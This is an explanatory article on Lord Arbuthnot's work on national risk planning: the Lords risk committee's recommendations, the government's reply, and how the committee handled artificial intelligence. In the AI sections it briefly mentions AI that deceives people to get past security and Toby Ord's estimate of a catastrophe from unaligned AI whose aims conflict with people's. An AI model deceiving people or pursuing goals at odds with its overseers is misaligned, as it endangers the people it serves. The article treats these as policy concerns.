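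The government could answer that a careful estimate of impact already accounts for such weaknesses, which is partly true. But planners cannot tell from a single impact score how much of the damage comes from the storm and how much from, say, a shortage of spare transformers, which they could do something about. The committee therefore proposed a second grid, plotting impact against vulnerability.

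### The recommendations and the government's answer

The government replied to the committee's 30 recommendations on 17 March 2022, in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*. Ministers accepted nine, agreed in principle with 18, rejected two and put off a decision on the remaining one, a new name for the secretariat. Agreement in principle could range from adopting much of a proposal to promising to consider it.

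One of the two rejected proposals would have legally required operators of critical national infrastructure, such as power stations, to publish audited plans for keeping their services running. Ministers said that departments already encouraged operators to make such plans, and that publishing them could create security risks. The other proposal was that the government should be prepared to pay volunteers for workdays they missed while helping in an emergency. Arbuthnot later told the Lords that neither was a central theme of the report. That is plainly true of the volunteers' pay but less true of the infrastructure plans, given how much of his case rested on the grid.

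The committee's most important proposal was an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, headed by a government chief risk officer and advised by a standing council of independent experts. It would set standards, audit departments' preparations and report on how ready the country was. The secretariat could do little of this. It had no power to make departments work together and did not formally audit their plans. Hargreaves described its approach as "carrot rather than stick". Charlotte Pickles, director of the think tank Reform, said that the Department for Education had entered the pandemic with no specific policy for one, because the Department of Health and Social Care led on pandemics.

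Some witnesses preferred a minister for resilience. Sir Oliver Letwin, the former cabinet minister who had gone with Arbuthnot to see the Post Office in 2012, thought such a minister would always lose arguments about money with the Chancellor. He wanted an independent body that had legal powers and could embarrass the government every year. It could not provide the money either, but it could make it harder for the government to hide neglect.

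The government's main worry was that a new body might weaken the accountability of the people who manage risks. This is a fair concern, because a department may rely on an outside body to spot problems it should find itself. But a body can audit a plan without taking it over, just as the National Audit Office examines departments' spending without becoming responsible for it. Ministers promised to consider the idea again after an internal review and the Covid inquiry, but they decided before the inquiry had finished. In January 2023, the Cabinet Office minister Baroness Neville-Rolfe told peers that the government had not chosen to set up a new body, as the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023) shows.

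#### Rare events and chain reactions

The committee wanted most risks assessed over five years, and rare, slow-moving and especially serious ones over 15 years as well. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had told members that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer". The committee's example of a neglected risk was the 2010 eruption of the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull, which closed 300 airports and disrupted seven million people's journeys. Volcanoes were not in the 2008 register. Sir John Beddington, the chief scientific adviser at the time of the eruption, said that nobody had thought about the risk from Iceland.

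Ministers agreed to look up to five years ahead where they could, but said that estimates of malicious risks became too uncertain after two. That is a good reason for caution about forecasting terrorism, but it does not apply to solar storms. A five-year window also changes little for the rarest events. The one-in-100-year solar storm has about a 5% chance of happening within five years, which would raise its score by only 0.4 of a point compared with the two-year window. When Lord Clement-Jones, a member of the committee, asked about longer horizons in the 2023 debate, Neville-Rolfe accepted that the main focus was on the next five years.

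The committee also criticised treating each risk separately. Jim Hall, an Oxford professor who studies infrastructure, described tests in which 40% of failures in the electricity system spread to other services. In another study, he found that 15% of homes were at risk of flooding, but 60% depended on infrastructure at risk of flooding. The committee wanted the NSRA to include scenarios in which one failure causes another. The government promised to run exercises to explore such links once it had finished the next edition of the NSRA. Its caution was understandable, since no country had solved the problem, according to Ian Lisk, who chaired a group of public bodies that checks parts of the assessment.

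#### Secrecy, local responders and the public

Members read the classified document and concluded that much of it did not need to be secret. Lisk told them that some agencies in his own group lacked the clearance to review everything. The committee asked the government to publish the less secret version except where doing so would directly endanger national security. Ministers agreed to share as much as possible but did not accept that test.

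The emergency services, councils and health bodies plan together in local resilience forums. Fiona Twycross, who chaired London's forum, said that the government often asked the forums to plan without giving them information it already had. The government replied that it shared information with them by default, including the likely consequences of security threats. Both may have been right, since ministers were describing their policy rather than what happened in practice. Ministers also accepted that the forums needed proper funding, and pointed to £7.5 million a year for three years.

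The committee and the government agreed most about exercises. The committee wanted regular rehearsals with ministers taking part, published lessons, and checks after one, two and five years on whether anyone had acted on them. The government agreed that all contingency plans should include rehearsals and said it would revive its national programme. It did not commit to the timetable for checks, which might have prevented a repeat of Exercise Cygnus, the 2016 pandemic exercise whose lessons the government did not fully act on.

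The committee had asked for a brochure every two years telling the public how to prepare for an emergency, modelled on the Swedish government's *If Crisis or War Comes*. Ministers replied only that they would consider how best to inform people. Arbuthnot told the Lords that Swedes had received their brochure well, and that the British should not be "treated like mushrooms".

### The 2023 debate and later reforms

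The government had published its resilience framework by the time the Lords debated the report on 12 January 2023. Resilience here means being able to withstand and recover from a shock, even one that nobody predicted. The framework, which ran to 2030, had three principles: a shared understanding of risk, prevention where possible, and the involvement of the whole of society.

Arbuthnot called the framework "a good start". He welcomed its first principle but found it "shy" about independent challenge, and he thought complacency would return without that challenge. On prevention, he distrusted a promise that the Treasury would "continue" to seek the best value for money, because he wanted the Treasury's approach to change. He also repeated a complaint by Elisabeth Braw, one of the committee's witnesses, that the framework barely mentioned the public.

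Neville-Rolfe told peers that the government had accepted nearly all the recommendations in whole or in part. She listed a new head of resilience, a ministerial subcommittee, more outside challenge to the NSRA and an annual statement to Parliament. Lord Berkeley, a Labour peer, asked whether anyone independent would monitor progress, and she said she would reflect on it.

Some of the new structure lasted. The Cabinet Office had separated long-term planning from crisis response, and in February 2024 the two still had different directors, with Hargreaves running the crisis side, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024). The framework had also promised a national academy for emergency training. The academy's head of training gave evidence at the first hearing of a new committee of peers on 12 March 2026, according to the National Resilience Committee's *Corrected oral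 evidence* (2026).

Arbuthnot's committee had wanted a permanent committee of both Houses to examine this work, with access to the NSRA. A committee of peers partly meets that request. But neither an academy, which trains people, nor a select committee, which makes recommendations, does the job of the auditor he had asked for.

### What it would cost, and who might gain

Arbuthnot acknowledged that a Chancellor would probably refuse to take money from schools and hospitals and spend it on a disaster that might not happen for twenty years. He replied that responsible governments have to spend money this way anyway, as Britain does when it builds nuclear submarines. He added that a power station rejected ten years earlier, because it would take ten years to come into service, could by then have been helping with the cost of living.

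The committee cited research estimating that measures to reduce disaster risk save about four times what they cost, on average. It also blamed the Treasury's method of discounting, which gives future benefits less weight than present ones. At 3.5% a year, for example, £1 of damage avoided in twenty years counts as about 50p today.

But an average does not show whether a particular measure is worth buying, and for rare events the exact odds matter a great deal. In an invented example, a solar storm would do £10 billion of damage, and better equipment would prevent half of it. If the yearly chance of the storm is one in 100, the equipment saves an average of £50 million a year. If it is one in 200, the equipment saves £25 million. This change in the estimate hardly alters the storm's position on the grid, but it halves the amount it makes sense to spend.

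Arbuthnot suggested asking instead whether we would want to be able to survive such an event if it happened. Everyone would say yes about any disaster, so the answer does not help decide how many transformers to buy. The question is a better argument for having a plan at all. His case was strongest on the cheaper proposals, such as exercises, sharing information and a register of how much useful life remains in the country's dams, bridges and power stations. Neville-Rolfe would not commit the government even to the register. Arbuthnot replied that without one, nobody would know when the money was needed.

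He had interests to declare. Besides his post at Thales UK, he was an adviser to the Electric Infrastructure Security Council, which works on protection against solar storms and electromagnetic pulse. The council had paid some of his travel and accommodation costs, and it submitted written evidence to his committee. By 2023 he chaired a company that advises on resilience. Such businesses could gain if the government spent more on preparing for emergencies, and the solar storm is the example readers have most reason to check against other sources. The proposal for an independent watchdog depends much less on his word, because Letwin and the statistician Sir David Spiegelhalter also argued for one, and Hargreaves himself had told the committee that finding a way to bring in independent challenge was probably his highest priority.

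## Artificial intelligence: what his committee heard and what he has said

The risk committee heard about artificial intelligence (AI) mainly from four witnesses on 13 January 2021 and from written evidence by the philosopher Toby Ord. The witnesses discussed it at length, but the committee's report barely mentioned it, and Arbuthnot has said even less about it. AI is harder to assess than his favourite example, the solar storm, in a system that ranks risks by likelihood and impact. Solar storms have happened before, and scientists can at least debate how often to expect another, which nobody can do for the worst dangers that people attribute to AI.

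### The technology session

Arbuthnot began by asking John Thornhill, innovation editor of the Financial Times, about the risks of growing dependence on technology. Thornhill replied that the dangers were connected and could combine in ways nobody foresaw. Arbuthnot then asked whether the problem was mostly cyberattacks. He pointed out that "every bit of the technology that we rely on depends on electricity" (House of Lords transcript, *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning*, 2021). The same concern had run through his Defence Committee's inquiry into electromagnetic pulse nine years earlier.

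Thornhill still put cyberattacks first, because they could damage many other services at once. When Arbuthnot asked whether the government was ready for them, Thornhill said he had "absolutely no idea". He noted the high reputation of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, but said the victims of an attack could be almost random. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks had disrupted a Russian oil company, an international law firm, American hospitals and a chocolate factory in Tasmania.

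Simon Beard, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, took up the point about electricity. He said that generating it was driving climate change, and that computer systems could fail because of bugs, accidents and natural disasters as well as attacks. Stephen Cave, who directed Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, was the first to raise AI. He warned that using it to automate hospitals or the energy grid could make them more complex and harder to oversee. Arbuthnot told him that questions about AI would come later, and other members asked them. Chairs share out the questions, so this isn't evidence that Arbuthnot lacked interest in the subject.

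### Whether to list AI as a risk

Cave thought the government was looking at technology in the wrong way because its risk assessment, the NSRA, picked out two digital dangers, cyberattacks and disinformation, as separate items. He argued that AI was a general technology, like steam or electricity. A committee considering the steam engine 200 years ago might have tried to stop boilers exploding and workers catching their hands in the gears, but it would have missed the growth of cities, the industrialisation of warfare and the new working class.

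He therefore advised planners to start with a short list of outcomes they wanted to avoid, such as civil unrest or the collapse of critical infrastructure, and ask what might make each one more likely. AI could contribute to several of them. Cave's example was unrest in the United States, where a mob had stormed the Capitol the week before. Disinformation was already feeding the unrest, and he asked members to imagine the effect if driverless lorries also put a few million truck drivers out of work. An official assessing disinformation alone would not see how job losses could add to the unrest.

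The drawback is that nobody may be responsible for a danger spread across many outcomes. Cave accepted that giving each risk to one department was sensible, though it encouraged departments to work in isolation. He wanted departments with digital expertise to advise all the others, and did not think the Cabinet Office needed stronger oversight powers to arrange this. But Arbuthnot's committee later proposed a new body, partly because it thought existing oversight was too weak.

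Beard had four complaints about the NSRA. It covered only the immediate future, although technological risks that needed action now might take years to reach their full extent. It treated risks as external events. It covered them separately, with most attention given to attacks, less to accidents and very little to failures of whole systems. And because it was classified, it did not receive the scrutiny he would expect for his own research.

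He gave an example from the Ministry of Defence, where Arbuthnot had once been procurement minister. Beard and his colleagues had found that the ministry assessed the risks of new technologies when it bought them, but only under current conditions. It did not consider how they would interact with other technologies 10, 20 or 30 years later, when it might still be using them.

Beard's evidence also partly supported the government's defence of its two-year window. He said some trained forecasters could make very good predictions about 12 months ahead, but there was no real evidence of anyone outperforming others beyond that. He recommended a structured discussion among people with different kinds of knowledge, with the process made public so that anyone left out could object. This might stop ministers from leaving out an AI disaster because they could not calculate the odds, though it would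 not tell them how likely one was in 2040.

Caroline Gorski, who ran Rolls-Royce's data business, R2 Data Labs, spoke about particular AI systems. The company had used AI to monitor aircraft engines since about 1999. When it began developing robots to inspect components, it needed to trust their results at least as much as those of human inspectors. The checks it devised became the Aletheia Framework, which it published for free in December 2020.

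Gorski said that public debate about AI ethics concentrated on fairness, meaning whether an algorithm reinforced existing prejudice. She wanted equal attention to trustworthiness and safety. By trustworthy she meant that a system goes on behaving as its developers expect. They have to control what goes into it, know what should come out and watch for "drift", in which a system that continues to learn gradually produces different results. Safety is about the harm a system causes, since it can reliably do something appalling. Gorski included psychological, political and economic harm, so the question of safety applied to YouTube as much as to Tesla.

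Gorski's distinction is useful because a company can pass one test and fail another. It is less useful for compiling a national list of risks, because a product's safety in one factory is little guide to what happens when millions of people use AI. She said that the risks of AI crossed borders and that no country could solve them alone.

Of the witnesses, Thornhill told members most clearly that experts disagreed about whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He put Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, at one end of the range of opinion and the roboticist Rodney Brooks at the other. His own worries were more immediate. He had been trying out GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, and expected such systems to multiply disinformation. He also saw a danger in not using AI, and in politicians blaming algorithms for their own unpopular decisions.

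Beard agreed that the science was unsettled. He compared teaching the public about AI to teaching everyone quantum mechanics in 1930, when physicists were still working it out. Lord Rees asked whether AI would lead to an arms race between cyberattackers and defenders. Beard said the race had been going on for 30 or 40 years and both sides were already using AI. He was particularly concerned about AI that deceived people, because people were often the weakest point in a system's security.

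### Ord's estimate

None of the four witnesses gave a probability for an AI catastrophe. Toby Ord, then a senior research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gave one in writing in *Three lines of defence*. Using figures from his book *The Precipice*, he put the chance that the next century would bring an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) at about one in six.

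Unaligned AI was the largest risk on his list, at about one in ten. He meant a highly capable, general-purpose AI whose aims conflict with those of people. He put engineered pandemics at one in 30, and nuclear war and climate change at one in 1,000 each. All the natural risks together, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, came to about one in 10,000.

Ord called these "rough personal estimates" and said other experts would differ. Nobody can check the figure for AI against past cases, as they can to some extent with volcanoes. But even if he had exaggerated the AI risk tenfold, the chance of an existential catastrophe would still be one in 100. His case for acting depends more on the size of the loss than on the exact odds.

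The government's method would have been poorly suited to showing a risk like this. As an illustration, if Ord's one in ten were spread evenly over the century, the chance of an AI catastrophe within the NSRA's two-year window would be about 0.2%, a tenth of the chance of a one-in-100-year solar storm. That would put AI about one point below the storm for likelihood. The much greater harm from an AI catastrophe could not make up the difference, because impact scores stop at five, however bad the event.

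The danger would depend on when someone built such a system, rather than being spread evenly over time. A two-year assessment might show almost no danger until shortly before the system was built.

### The three lines of defence

Ord asked for more attention to AI and proposed a structure known in business as three lines of defence, in which the people who run an activity manage its risks, a separate team checks that they do, and independent auditors examine both.

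In Ord's version, eight small units inside government departments would handle extreme risks from day to day. The AI unit, in the business department, would promote safety research, track progress in the field and bring more technical experts into government. A unit in the Ministry of Defence would work to keep AI out of the systems that command and control nuclear weapons. Another would deal with threats to the electricity grid, including solar storms and electromagnetic pulse, both long-standing concerns of Arbuthnot's.

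A new deputy national security adviser for extreme risks would hold the departments to account, supported by an Office for Risk Management. A National Extreme Risks Institute outside government would audit the work and advise the deputy. It would be legally independent and able to raise its own money.

The whole scheme would cost £8.26 million a year, about half for the three lines themselves and half for the first changes they would make. The AI unit would have three officials, two of them mainly coordinating with other parts of government, and would cost about £260,000. The biological unit would have six officials and cost £514,000, although Ord thought engineered pandemics were only a third as likely as unaligned AI to cause an existential catastrophe. Other units would also do some work on AI, and the figures exclude the cost of most projects. Even so, three officials could do little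 more than persuade other parts of government to take AI seriously.

The committee's Office for Preparedness and Resilience resembled parts of this scheme, but the two proposals divided the work differently.

| Task | Ord | The committee |
|---|---|---|
| Managing each risk | Eight new units in departments | Existing lead departments |
| Bringing departments together | Deputy national security adviser | Civil Contingencies Secretariat |
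| Producing the NSRA | Deputy national security adviser | Civil Contingencies Secretariat |
| Independent audit | National Extreme Risks Institute | Office for Preparedness and Resilience |

In Ord's plan, the nearest equivalent to the committee's chief risk officer is the deputy national security adviser, who would be more of a manager, responsible for getting departments to act. Ord left the auditing to people outside government, while the committee had one body both set standards and check whether departments met them. The committee's arrangement was simpler, but Ord's auditors would have been freer to say that the standards were wrong.

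The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee could have reached its proposal without Ord's influence, despite the likeness. Several witnesses had asked for some kind of independent challenge, and when the committee argued for its proposed office, it cited Sir Oliver Letwin, Sir David Spiegelhalter and others, but not Ord.

### What the report concluded

The committee gave AI very little space in its report. It named AI among the case studies on which it had taken evidence, but none of the report's 11 boxed features was about AI. The features included ones on climate change, space weather, biological security, Covid-19, an Icelandic volcano and a damaged reservoir in Derbyshire.

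The committee returned to AI in a passage on international cooperation, writing that Cave, Beard, Gorski and Thornhill had all "highlighted the value of international efforts" to deal with its risks. They had, but their views differed on how much countries could do alone. Gorski had said that countries could not solve the problem separately. Cave had said that "the bulk of what needs to be done can be done domestically", although he also wanted international standards for responsible AI. Thornhill doubted that new international institutions would get far and urged Britain to do what it could by itself. In the recommendation that followed, the committee called for a global system to detect new diseases but for nothing comparable on AI.

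Members made more use of what the technology witnesses said on other subjects. They cited Thornhill on Sweden's national emergency exercises and the need for top leaders to take part, and Beard on how to think about the future without being misled by "hype".

Some of the general recommendations would still have helped with AI. The committee wanted the government to reassess fast-changing risks more than once a year. It borrowed the idea of a risk's "velocity" from a group at the Alan Turing Institute, which had warned that a danger could move quickly from unlikely to likely. It noted that a new government office would gather information on emerging technologies, but that the government had no plans to use it in the NSRA. The government might therefore have learned of a sudden advance in AI and still left its list of national risks unchanged.

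The committee came close to Cave's advice when it said that the NSRA should concentrate on the outcomes of emergencies, with a shorter list of very serious risks that needed their own plans. But it relied on other witnesses and had a different reason. Members thought that planning for a common consequence, such as a long power cut, would help the country cope whatever the cause. Cave was more interested in how a technology might make the power cut more likely. His approach offers more chance of preventing harm from AI, but is less useful than the committee's once something has gone wrong.

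The difference matters most for the existential catastrophe Ord described, from which he said nobody recovers. The committee thought general resilience was the right response to increasingly unpredictable risks, and much of its report was about helping the country recover. Emergency supplies and well-rehearsed volunteers would help after an AI-assisted attack on the grid, but only work done beforehand would help with the worst case on Ord's list.

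The government has since moved some way towards Cave's view. In the 2023 National Risk Register, it described AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that develops over a long period. It recognised that advances in AI could also affect sudden emergencies, for example by increasing disinformation. This was better than treating AI as one more event like a flood, but the register as a whole was still a list of separate risks.

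### Arbuthnot's own position

Arbuthnot has not set out a view of AI comparable to his views on solar storms or electromagnetic pulse. He put his name to the committee's report, but 12 peers agreed the text, and it is not a statement of his personal opinions. At the end of the technology session he said that it had taken members "in directions that we were not really expecting". He picked out two ideas to follow up, Sweden's involvement of all its citizens and Thornhill's suggestion that science-fiction writers might see connections that policy analysts missed. He asked Thornhill to send some questions for the writers. He did not mention AI when he opened the Lords debate on the report in January 2023.

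Two other members of the committee, Lord Browne and Lord Clement-Jones, are on a list of supporters kept by ControlAI, a campaign group that wants binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Arbuthnot was not on the list in May 2026. That does not mean he opposes regulation, since he may, for example, never have been asked to join it.

His views on computers are much clearer, because of the Post Office scandal. Horizon was not AI, but the central issue was what Gorski called trustworthiness. She gave the example of a customer who checks an algorithm's estimate of an energy bill against what they paid the year before. Sub-postmasters had no such independent check on Horizon, and the courts presumed that the computer was right. Arbuthnot's rule of looking for errors before accusing anyone would make as much sense for a company or government department that relies on AI to make accusations.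 It does not show whether he shares Ord's fear of a system that works extremely well towards the wrong ends.
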